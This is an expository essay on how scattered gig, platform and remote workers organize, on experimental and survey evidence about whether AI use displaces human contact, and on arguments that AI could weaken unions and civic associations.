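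Opaque rules make retaliation hard to prove. A courier who gets few orders after a protest can't tell whether the company is punishing them or business is slow. Companies can also cut off a worker's access to the app, which amounts to dismissal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. Drivers in other countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Workers this worried about losing their accounts have good reason to avoid a strike.

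High turnover breaks up whatever ties workers form. If 100 couriers join a chat group and a tenth of those still in the job quit each month, about 28 will be left after a year.

Most platforms also classify their workers as self-employed. In the United States, the federal law that protects union organizing excludes independent contractors, and antitrust law can treat contractors who agree on a price as an illegal cartel.

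### How common these systems are

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The table shows the share of managers whose firms used each kind of software.

| Country | Any tool | To instruct workers | To monitor workers | To evaluate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
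| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Far fewer people work under anything like a delivery app than under algorithmic management as the OECD measured it. The OECD counted a firm if it used even one tool, including ordinary software for scheduling shifts or recording hours. Tools that punish poor performance were much less common, used by an average of 14 percent of firms across the countries.

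Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management tools. But the union body TUAC points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that firms mainly consulted managers.

### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

In early 2021, workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted on whether to join a union. The sociologist Teke Wiggin studied how Amazon fought the union drive. He drew on 42 interviews with workers and on court records that he got through a freedom of information request.

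Boguslaw (2025) describes the findings in The American Prospect. Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices it normally uses to direct and discipline workers, along with questions that workers thought were meant to identify union supporters. At meetings where managers argued against the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Amazon also quickly eased working conditions, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". A company that enforces its work pace through software can relax it during a campaign and tighten it again after the vote.

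The union had few existing ties to build on. The warehouse had opened during the pandemic, and few workers knew one another, according to *It'll Take a Movement* (2021). Workers said Amazon used social distancing as an excuse to keep them even further apart. Organizers relied on phone calls and Zoom instead of mass meetings. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "spacing" for employers' use of technology to reduce communication among workers. They list it with surveillance and anti-union propaganda as ways employers use digital technology to fight unions.

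The union lost by 1,798 votes to 738. Wiggin's interviews are good evidence of what Amazon did, but they can't show how many votes this changed. American employers held compulsory anti-union meetings and threatened to close workplaces long before they had this software.

Two later votes suggest that the software wasn't decisive. Labor officials found that Amazon had interfered in the first Bessemer election and ordered a new one. The 2022 count was much closer, at 993 to 875 against the union, with several hundred ballots in dispute. That spring, workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted 2,654 to 2,131 for a new union founded by current and former employees, who had spent months talking to people in the break rooms and at the bus stop outside. Amazon contested the result, and two years later the union still had no contract.

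### Couriers in Turin, London and Brighton

Many couriers wait for orders in the same places, although they don't share a break room. In *Riders on the Storm*, Tassinari and Maccarrone (2020) studied protests by couriers for Deliveroo in London and Brighton and for Foodora in Turin. They interviewed 15 couriers and trade unionists who had taken part, along with others who knew the cases. They also attended four meetings of couriers and collected more than 500 documents.

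In both countries the first strike began after the company announced it would pay by the delivery instead of by the hour. In London about 150 moped drivers gathered outside Deliveroo's head office in August 2016, and hundreds of couriers logged out of the app on and off for six days. Deliveroo agreed not to impose the new system on everyone. After the Turin strike two months later, Foodora raised its pay per delivery but refused to restore hourly pay, and it did not renew the contracts of some of the most active protesters.

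Couriers met while waiting for orders in squares and outside busy restaurants. Because the app had replaced supervisors, no manager was there to listen. Couriers began airing grievances in chat groups meant for arranging shifts, and then set up their own groups. In London, Brazilian moped drivers who already knew one another through their local community played a large part in the first protests. Personal ties mattered in the same way among the Freedom Summer volunteers McAdam studied.

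Interviewees estimated that only 15 to 25 percent of couriers joined the protests, mostly regulars who depended on the income. In Turin, almost three-quarters of the workforce had earlier backed a letter of demands to the company. The gap is consistent with free-riding, though couriers may also have feared losing work.

The companies responded with some of the methods described above. Couriers reported bonuses timed to coincide with planned protests. Those in Brighton said Deliveroo gave moped drivers more orders after the first protests, which quieted the drivers' complaints about pay. As experienced couriers left, those working together knew one another less well, which made it easier for the companies to divide them. Most of this evidence comes from activists, and Tassinari and Maccarrone acknowledge that it can't explain why other couriers didn't take part.

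Because the British couriers were self-employed, they could strike by logging out, without following the strict rules on ballots and notice that apply to employees. But their status was a serious drawback when they wanted to bargain. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a small union, the IWGB, could not compel Deliveroo to negotiate, largely because couriers were free to send substitutes. By then Deliveroo had signed a voluntary agreement with the GMB, a larger and older union.

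### Two kinds of delivery work in China

In *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei found that Chinese couriers who work alone through an app strike more often than those who report to a shared station, so meeting other workers is not enough to make strikes more likely. The study draws on 68 interviews and 87 cases of worker mobilization. Station couriers had a supervisor who could hear their complaints. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the app-only couriers distrusted the software's decisions and had no manager to talk to when it changed their pay.

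These couriers organized through social media. Four or five of them, typically full-time workers with higher incomes, formed a core group and often met for dinner after work. Some had learned in factories how to protest. They recruited about ten others to patrol the streets during a strike, and some patrols attacked couriers who kept working or damaged their scooters. This violence was a crude penalty for free riding, and it suggests that the organizers couldn't rely on solidarity alone.

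Zhao and Luo (2023), in *The Old Conflict in the New Economy*, give a reason to doubt that station couriers strike less. One of them worked as a courier in southern China for 18 months, and the two conducted 60 interviews. They learned of at least five strikes in the area, none of which reached the news. Lei's data came partly from news reports, which tend to cover only large strikes.

*Small-scale worker resistance impacts food delivery economy in China* (Dean, 2021) reports that researchers at Cornell University found similar hidden "mini-strikes", which small groups of couriers arranged on the messaging app WeChat. Each courier could strike from anywhere by not taking orders.

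The Chinese government seems to tolerate small strikes better than lasting networks. In 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, a courier whose chat groups linked about 14,000 other couriers, and held him for almost a year.

### Drivers' online forums

Ride-hail drivers have fewer places to wait together than couriers do, and many share information on forums such as UberPeople. Michael David Maffie (2020) surveyed American drivers and found that those who communicated with other drivers online more often were more interested in joining a union or drivers' association. These conversations may have increased their interest, or drivers who already wanted a union may have sought out other drivers online.

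Drivers can also use online contacts to act together. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told a television station that they all switched off their apps for a few minutes before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of cars and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on. They needed no officers or dues, but they could not negotiate a better pricing rule, and the company could change the existing one at any time. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 platform managers to examine whether such resistance inadvertently strengthens the systems workers oppose.

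### When dispersed workers organized

Researchers at the University of Leeds counted 1,271 protests by platform workers in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020, most commonly over pay. Many of the strikes described here began when a company changed its pay rules for everyone, which gave scattered workers the same grievance on the same day. A core of full-time workers then organized the others through chat groups that the company didn't control.

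Face-to-face contact also helped. The organizers in Lei's study had dinner together, and the groups in Turin, London and Brighton held social events and bicycle repair sessions to maintain ties after the first strikes. In Turin and Brighton, activist social centers lent the groups rooms. These cases support Goodwin and Jasper's view that organizers can create their own mobilizing structures, although many drew on older ones. In Bologna, couriers built their own informal union, but the city branch of CGIL, Italy's largest traditional union, later took over representing them.

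Even well-organized workers can lose if the company leaves. Foodora couriers in Toronto won a ruling in February 2020 that they could unionize. In April the company announced it was leaving Canada. Officials counted the ballots in June, and nearly 90 percent were for the union.

### Bargaining rights for drivers and couriers

Massachusetts and California let ride-hail drivers bargain without becoming employees. Massachusetts voters approved their state's law in November 2024. There, a group that signs up 5 percent of active drivers can get the others' contact details from the companies, and a group that signs up 25 percent can bargain for all drivers in the state. Only drivers who gave more rides than the median over the past six months count as active. With 60,000 drivers, for example, about 30,000 would be active, so organizers would need 1,500 signatures to get the contact details and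 7,500 to bargain. State officials must approve any agreement, which helps protect it from antitrust challenges.

California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers about 800,000 drivers. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition as part of a deal that reduced the insurance they must carry. Neither state's law covers food couriers, and both are too new to show whether drivers will keep a union going between contracts.

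The European Union has concentrated on employment status and management software. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive covers an estimated 43 million people. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, it presumes that workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and must give workers a private channel to communicate and organize. This channel could replace some of the contact workers used to have in a shared workplace.

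Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A few others already had some of the required rules. Unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

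Couriers have also organized around the new law. In Greece, 14 delivery workers' unions jointly asked the labor ministry for stronger protections in October (Simits 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*).

Employee status may do little for couriers who work for a subcontractor, since they could be bargaining with a small firm that doesn't control the app. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe this problem in German food delivery and support requiring platforms to employ couriers directly.

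Courts and regulators have already acted under older laws. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts if they missed work, even when sick or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Such penalties may deter companies from using software to punish activists, but organizing still depends on having activists in the first place.

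### Remote and contracted office work

Remote office workers also lack a shared workplace, but most are employees with a salary, named colleagues and regular meetings. Remote work can still narrow their ties. Longqi Yang and colleagues (2022) studied the messages and calls of about 61,000 Microsoft employees before and after the company sent them home in 2020. They estimated that remote work cut the share of collaboration time employees spent with contacts outside their usual groups by about a quarter. Organizers need such contacts to spread a union drive beyond one team.

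Employers also usually own the channels remote workers use to talk. In 2019 the US labor board ruled that companies may generally stop employees from using work email to organize, so organizers have to collect private addresses one by one.

Remote workers have organized where they had help. Technology staff at The New York Times, many of them working from home, voted 404 to 88 to unionize in 2022. They struck for a week in November 2024 and won a contract the next month. The union that already represented the paper's journalists supported them, and the technology staff's skills were hard to replace at short notice.

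Alex Wood, Vili Lehdonvirta and Mark Graham (2018) conducted 107 interviews and surveyed 658 freelancers in Asia and Africa who found work through internet platforms. The freelancers used social media groups to share advice and support, but the groups were divided by nationality, occupation and platform, and unions were absent.

Like the couriers, contracted office workers can face a company that controls their work but won't bargain, even when they can meet every day. In 2023 a team in Austin, Texas, that worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionize. Google, which owns YouTube, denied that it was their employer and refused to negotiate. Cognizant laid the team off in February 2024 when its contract with Google ended, and some of the workers learned of the layoffs while a colleague was asking the city council for support.

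## Experiments and surveys on whether AI use displaces human contact

People can now turn to an AI system for company, advice or help they might once have sought from a friend or colleague. If they see less of one another as a result, organizers will have fewer relationships to build on, even where no employer is trying to keep workers apart. The evidence so far is mixed. In the best trial of everyday use, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks met slightly more people in person and felt slightly less lonely. At work, one field experiment found that AI increased contact among colleagues, another found little change, and a study of workers' intentions suggested less contact. None of these researchers measured whether people joined, led or organized anything.

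### How people use AI

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Gallup finding that 30 percent of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a week. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or fictional character, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Most of the teenage users spent more time with their real friends than with AI companions.

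Adults mainly use general assistants such as ChatGPT for practical purposes. Researchers who classified 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations found that only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, while more than three-quarters involved writing, looking for information or practical guidance. Any effect of AI on human contact may therefore depend more on the many people who use chatbots for practical tasks than on the much smaller number who befriend them.

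### Companion chatbots and time with other people

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. The link was fairly weak. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on in-person time. The researchers found similar links for people who used chatbots for companionship and for those who told them more about their personal lives.

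Heavier users also reported lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because they spent less time with other people. Their estimates support a weaker claim, since in-person time accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the link between chatbot use and well-being. The estimate for the rest is too imprecise to show whether it differs from zero.

The researchers also can't tell whether chatbot use reduced in-person contact, because they asked about such contact only in the second survey and so don't know whether it had fallen over the year. A man who moved to a new city, knew nobody there and started talking to a chatbot in the evenings would look the same in the data as a man whose chatbot had gradually replaced his friends.

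*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey, found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. This fits the idea that people with few friends seek out chatbots, but the study surveyed people only once, so it can't show which causes which either.

Nearly two-thirds of participants dropped out between the two later surveys, which adds to the doubt. Most dropped out because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe, but others may remain. For example, if heavy users with active social lives were too busy to answer again, the heavy users who returned would be more isolated than heavy users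 in general.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial in which 183 people were assigned to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. Halfway through, the Replika group was somewhat more likely to want company or someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

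Only 155 people finished the Replika study, about 78 in each group. A comparison of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.1 or 0.2. The study is good evidence that using a new chatbot for ten minutes a day does not quickly transform most people's social lives, but much weaker evidence about people who have talked to the same character for hours a day over several years.

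OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly varied whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialized less, but the researchers did not assign how much people used it, and every group had a chatbot. The link between heavy use and loneliness therefore has the same problem as the Character.AI surveys, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

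Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. They measured short-term changes in how people felt, so their results don't contradict the Character.AI findings. A chatbot might relieve loneliness at first but leave a person with fewer friends a year later. Someone who feels better after a chat has less reason to call a friend, but may also be in a better mood to do so. A trial would need to follow people for many months to find out which effect is larger.

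### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had people who already used AI give it up, much as earlier researchers had paid people to leave Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 percent of whom used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. Software enforced this by blocking more than 30 popular assistants.

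People who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.10 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also reported more in-person interactions, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more supported by others. The gap in daily interactions widened over the two weeks. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

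Afterward, people in the two-week group described how their social lives had changed. About 42 percent of their answers mentioned improvement, about the same share mentioned little or no change, and 9 percent described worse or mixed results. In 8 percent of the answers, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for the kind of help they usually sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation. People directly replacing each other's help with a chatbot's may therefore be only a small part of the explanation.

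Random assignment makes this the best evidence that ordinary AI use can reduce human contact, but participants knew they were giving up AI. Some may have treated it as a chance to be more sociable, or noticed conversations they would otherwise have forgotten. Zhao and colleagues also found no sign that people who used AI most each day benefited most from stopping, which we would expect if AI displaced contact hour for hour. Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

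The fall in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after people could use AI again. That result is less certain, because 76 percent of the two-week group answered the last survey but only 66 percent of the one-day group did. Those who had gone two weeks without AI said they were still using it less, but usage records from some participants showed no clear difference between the groups, so it is hard to tell what kept them less lonely.

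### Asking colleagues for help

A person who asks a colleague for help often also learns what the colleague knows and whether to trust them, and may owe them a favor. To find out whether AI makes such requests less likely, Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine several work situations in which they had completed a task with or without AI. The workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

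| Task | Change in willingness to seek help after using AI | Clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Down 0.41 points | Yes |
| Getting feedback on a draft | Down 0.26 points | Yes |
| Getting reassurance about one's view | Down 0.17 points | No |
| Looking up information | Down 0.12 points | No |

AI lowered willingness to seek help by an average of 0.24 points across all four tasks. Willingness was about 0.3 points higher when colleagues could see the worker's conversation with the AI than when it was private. These figures imply that willingness fell by roughly 0.4 points with private AI use and about 0.1 points with shared use. Some participants said a shared conversation would save them from explaining the problem from scratch and show that they had already tried to solve it.

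The participants were reporting intentions about an imaginary colleague. In a real office, someone might ask for help anyway because the colleague sits at the next desk, or because the AI's answer turned out to be wrong. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. More skeptical workers might keep asking their colleagues.

### When AI brought colleagues together

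By contrast, a field experiment at a European technology services company found that giving employees an AI assistant increased their contact with colleagues. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, studied 316 employees in 42 teams. Some received an assistant customized with the company's information, while others worked as usual. After three months, the employees with AI worked and shared knowledge with more colleagues, and exchanged knowledge more often.

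The researchers suggest that AI saved employees time they could spend with colleagues and made them more useful to consult. Specialists gained most as sources of knowledge, while generalists completed more extra projects. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the generalists as mainly sales staff.

The result might not hold once everyone has the tool. Employees without an assistant that can search the company's files have a good reason to go to a colleague who has one, but that reason disappears when they get their own. The earlier version of the paper describes random assignment of whole teams, while the later version describes random assignment of individual team members. If people with and without AI worked on the same teams, more of the effect could have come from those without it seeking out those with it.

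### One person with AI against two without

Employers also influence how much contact workers have, since they decide how many people work on a task. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran a one-day online workshop in 2024 with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned employees to develop a product idea alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Independent experts rated the ideas without knowing who had produced them.

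| Who worked on the idea | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and giving a person with AI a partner improved the average idea very little. A manager who cared only about average quality might stop paying for pairs. But the researchers decided who worked alone, so they could not learn whether employees with AI would choose to work that way. They also studied only a single day, and a partner may be more valuable on a project that lasts months and needs support from several departments.

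People who worked with AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those who worked alone without it. This suggests that AI can supply some of what makes teamwork pleasant, but it doesn't show that AI creates a relationship a worker could rely on in a dispute with the employer.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used records from 7,137 employees at 66 large companies. About half received Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which could draft emails and summarize messages and meetings, for six months. They spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email on average. Those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks cut their email time by about 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent.

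Although Copilot users spent less time on email, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an account of the same experiment, reports that they replied to as many email conversations as other employees did and spent about as much time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues point out that workers can change how they handle email on their own but can't shorten a meeting alone. The typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole office reorganizes around AI.

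### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The clearest evidence that people are asking one another for help less often comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer strangers' questions for free. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. They estimated that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to these sites. The comparison matters because activity had already been declining. The decline was not limited to beginners' questions and duplicates.

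Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) also found a fall in activity at Stack Overflow, but no clear fall in discussions of the same topics on Reddit. They suggest that Reddit's communities held up better because people go there partly for one another's company. If so, AI is a greater threat to groups that mainly supply answers than to groups whose members also enjoy meeting. But the two sites differ in many other ways, including how strictly moderators reject questions.

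Mutual-help sites can also support collective action. Stack Overflow's users elect volunteer moderators. In June 2023, many moderators there and on its sister sites went on strike because the company had restricted their power to remove posts they thought AI had written. Their representatives negotiated new rules with the company that August. The moderators already knew one another and had places to talk, and the company depended on their unpaid work. As fewer people ask and answer questions on such a site, it has fewer regular users who might become moderators.

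### Why the results differ

The workplace studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The office workers given imaginary situations reported what they would do about a single task just after using AI, while the employees in the European experiment had three months to use the time they saved. Both results could be right, since AI could make a worker less likely to ask for help with a draft but leave them more time for a joint project.

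Chow and colleagues compared a general assistant with one that had access to the company's information, and found no clear difference in willingness to seek help. The type of tool may still matter, since an assistant that draws on company files can point an employee to the colleague who wrote them. Either people are poor at imagining how such a tool would affect them, or something else made the European company different, such as how few employees had the assistant.

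Most of these experiments also gave AI to scattered individuals or took it away from them, so, like the Facebook trials, they can't show what happens when everyone's habits change together. They could understate the effect because, as Zhang and colleagues note, when someone spends an evening with an AI companion, their friends and family lose company too.

De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, have registered a trial that should provide better evidence on behavior. They planned to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork, assign some to work in pairs, and give AI to half. They are recording how often people consult their partner and a supervisor, and at what stage of the work, rather than asking about intentions. The trial is due to end on February 28, 2027. It can reliably detect only fairly large changes, of about 0.4 standard deviations,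 and freelancers hired for one job may have little reason to build a lasting relationship.

The trial's listed outcomes do not include joining a group, attending its meetings or taking on a role in it. The completed studies of companions and workplaces measured contact, feelings, intentions or output. Contact is a poor substitute for measuring group participation, since the British broadband study found that party membership could fall without any clear change in how often people saw friends. To learn whether AI affects participation in groups, researchers would need to follow AI users and nonusers for a year or more and ask which groups they belong to and what they do in them.

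## The argument that AI would weaken the capacity to organize

The argument that AI would weaken people's capacity to organize combines a theory of how AI could displace people with older research on associations, because nobody has yet measured whether AI users leave their groups. The counterargument is that AI also makes organizing easier and gives people new reasons to organize. For example, Americans have already formed hundreds of groups to fight data center construction.

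### Three ways AI could weaken organizing

Kulveit and colleagues think AI will spread into personal life partly because it can supply affection, patience and understanding that most people can't easily get from one another. They expect it to fill many of the roles of coworkers, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. They don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but worry that people would lose influence over how culture changes. McAdam's research on recruitment also gives reason to worry that a tenant who asks a chatbot about a leaking roof, instead of a neighbor, may never get to know the one who is starting a tenants' group.

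Unions lose bargaining power when employers can use AI to do union members' work. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day in lost business. If AI can keep 70 percent of the business running, the company loses only $300,000 a day and can hold out more than three times as long on the same savings. The strikers still lose as much pay each day as before, however well organized they are.

Workers' share of income is a rough measure of how much an economy depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 percent of US GDP and describe it as stable for over a century. A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, is roughly half of gross domestic income. Because the two measures differ, the gap between them doesn't show a decline. The narrower share did begin falling long before AI could do much office work, so its decline is weak evidence that AI has already reduced workers'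 bargaining power.

Governments may also come to need citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, which need little tax from their citizens and have less reason to give them a say. Such a state could protect people's incomes by sharing AI profits, but people would then depend on the state more than it depended on them. AI could also run surveillance and weapons. Rulers would then rely less on police and soldiers who might refuse orders, and they might stop unrest before it spread. Kerley (2025), in *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, warns that governments could link surveillance to the systems that allocate resources, and so control people with little need for their cooperation.

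Kulveit and colleagues mention unions' loss of leverage but say little else about associations. The table separates their arguments from what research on associations would add.

| Change | What Kulveit and colleagues argue | What research on associations adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts as companion and coworker | People rely on AI for support and help they once got from others | Organizers have fewer personal ties through which to recruit |
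| AI does workers' jobs | Strikes and unions lose leverage | Unions lose members, dues and the workplaces where members meet |
| AI replaces taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Governments have less reason to make concessions and can suppress unrest more easily | People see less point in joining groups, and more risk |

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI companions will replace socializing and so weaken civil society, that job losses will cripple unions, and that AI surveillance will deter dissent. It compares Tunisia, where an independent union federation pushed new rulers toward democracy after the 2011 uprising, with Egypt, where earlier governments had repressed or co-opted such groups. The contrast helps explain why unions matter, but it is not evidence about AI's effects.

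The essay also suggests that people could still boycott technology companies, which need customers even when they don't need workers. But Kulveit and colleagues expect consumers to lose influence too, because people who no longer earn wages have less money to withhold.

### How the losses could feed one another

In the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies turn the profits from replacing people into political influence, which lets them replace more. Associations suggest a second loop:

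1. People belong to fewer groups, and those groups have fewer members and leaders.
2. They put up weaker resistance when employers or governments want to replace people with AI.
3. Employers and governments replace people faster.
4. People lose workplaces, income and contacts that had sustained their groups, so still more groups close.

The link from weaker groups to weaker resistance has the most evidence, including the political losses that followed right-to-work laws, while the argument's last step has the least.

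A loop like this can also fade out. Suppose a region has 1,000 groups and AI directly causes 100 to close. If the weaker resistance then leads to 50 more closures, those lead to 25, and so on, the region eventually loses 200 groups and keeps 800. The losses would keep growing only if each round caused at least as many closures as the one before. Nobody has measured whether that is likely. Job losses could also counter the decline by giving people a reason to organize.

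### Why a small loss of contacts could matter

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a modest fall in contact could turn a growing campaign into a shrinking one. Suppose each activist meets six possible recruits and one in five of them joins. Each activist then brings in an average of 1.2 new activists, who do the recruiting in the next round. If each activist meets only four people, the average falls to 0.8.

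| People each activist meets | New recruits per activist | New recruits in round ten, starting with 100 activists |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 619 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 11 |

Losing a third of their contacts would cut the activists' recruiting in the tenth round by 98 percent. But small losses matter this much only when each activist was recruiting about one other before the loss. An activist who met ten people and lost a third of those contacts would still recruit about 1.3 others, and the campaign would keep growing.

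The model treats every contact as new, but in a real town two activists may know the same people, and the supply of possible recruits eventually runs out. The model also assumes that activists recruit for one round and then stop, whereas a club's members might recruit for years. A congregation can bring in a hundred people at once.

The share of contacts who join also varies. It may depend on how many people are already taking part, as in threshold models, or rise when people are angrier. If a wave of layoffs raised it from one in five to one in three, four contacts would yield 1.3 recruits, more than the 1.2 that six contacts yielded before. People can also join without meeting an activist, as the students who read about Greensboro in the newspaper did. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants doesn't provide these numbers, because it counted all in-person interactions, most of which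 had nothing to do with recruiting.

### Whether AI destroys civic institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mainly mean the rule of law, universities and the press. They argue that people who hand tasks to AI don't develop expertise, that officials who follow its output skip the debates in which somebody might have objected, and that AI leads people to deal with one another less.

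The claim about isolation bears most directly on associations. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI can't take part in what Putnam calls generalized reciprocity. If a neighbor helps a newcomer fill in a school form, the newcomer may later help somebody else. A chatbot can explain the form just as well, but using it doesn't give anyone a neighbor who might return the favor.

The experiments so far support a much weaker claim than Hartzog and Silbey's. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became only slightly less lonely, and at one European company, employees with AI worked with more colleagues. But Hartzog and Silbey are partly predicting what will happen as AI use deepens, and short trials can't rule that out.

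Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied that every claim of damage needs a baseline. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. Many people can't afford a lawyer, for instance, so their alternative to flawed legal help from AI is often no help. Perlman disclosed that he wrote the reply with help from the AI model Claude.

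Perlman's objection applies to associations too. Only about three in ten American adults say they belong to a group, which means many people who spend an evening with a chatbot would otherwise have watched television. Further losses can still do harm, though, because losing a group that can run a campaign matters more in a town that has only two than in a town that has twenty.

The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that was already under way, and points out that people inside newspapers and universities had been losing respect for rules and hierarchy for years. American associations also began to decline decades before AI was widely available, so AI could at most worsen the trend.

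### How AI could help small groups

AI makes it cheaper for small groups to read documents, write letters, translate leaflets and keep records. But lower costs do little to solve Olson's free-rider problem in a large group. If AI halved the cost of the campaign to save the town's bus service, a resident's return on a $10 gift would rise only from half a cent to one cent.

AI could help more with jobs that it makes small enough for one volunteer to do. A resident might be unwilling to spend 40 hours reading a developer's planning application, but willing to spend two hours checking an AI summary of it. The neighbors would benefit even if none of them helped.

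Activists have also used AI for work they could hardly have done by hand. Chenoweth (2025) reports in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that activists used it during Russia's 2018 elections to scan millions of hours of video from polling stations. The software counted people entering and voting and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists identify likely fraud. The government then stopped releasing the footage. Kerley reports that anticorruption groups in Peru, Brazil and Ukraine used AI to search public documents for signs that officials were enriching themselves.

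Groups with few resources may need simpler help. Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026), in *AMINA*, interviewed 27 people who do charitable work in Iranian immigrant groups, many of which are informal and coordinate through the messaging app Telegram. They and some of these volunteers then designed an AI assistant to help with reports, reminders and work in several languages. Seven practitioners who evaluated a prototype thought it could reduce paperwork and help scattered groups collaborate. Their reactions suggest a need for this kind of help, but can't show whether the assistant would help a group keep its volunteers.

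*AI and Civil Society*, a report from CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organizations, describes groups that build their own small language models and datasets because they don't trust commercial ones. It also finds that many organizations lack the money and technical knowledge to do the same.

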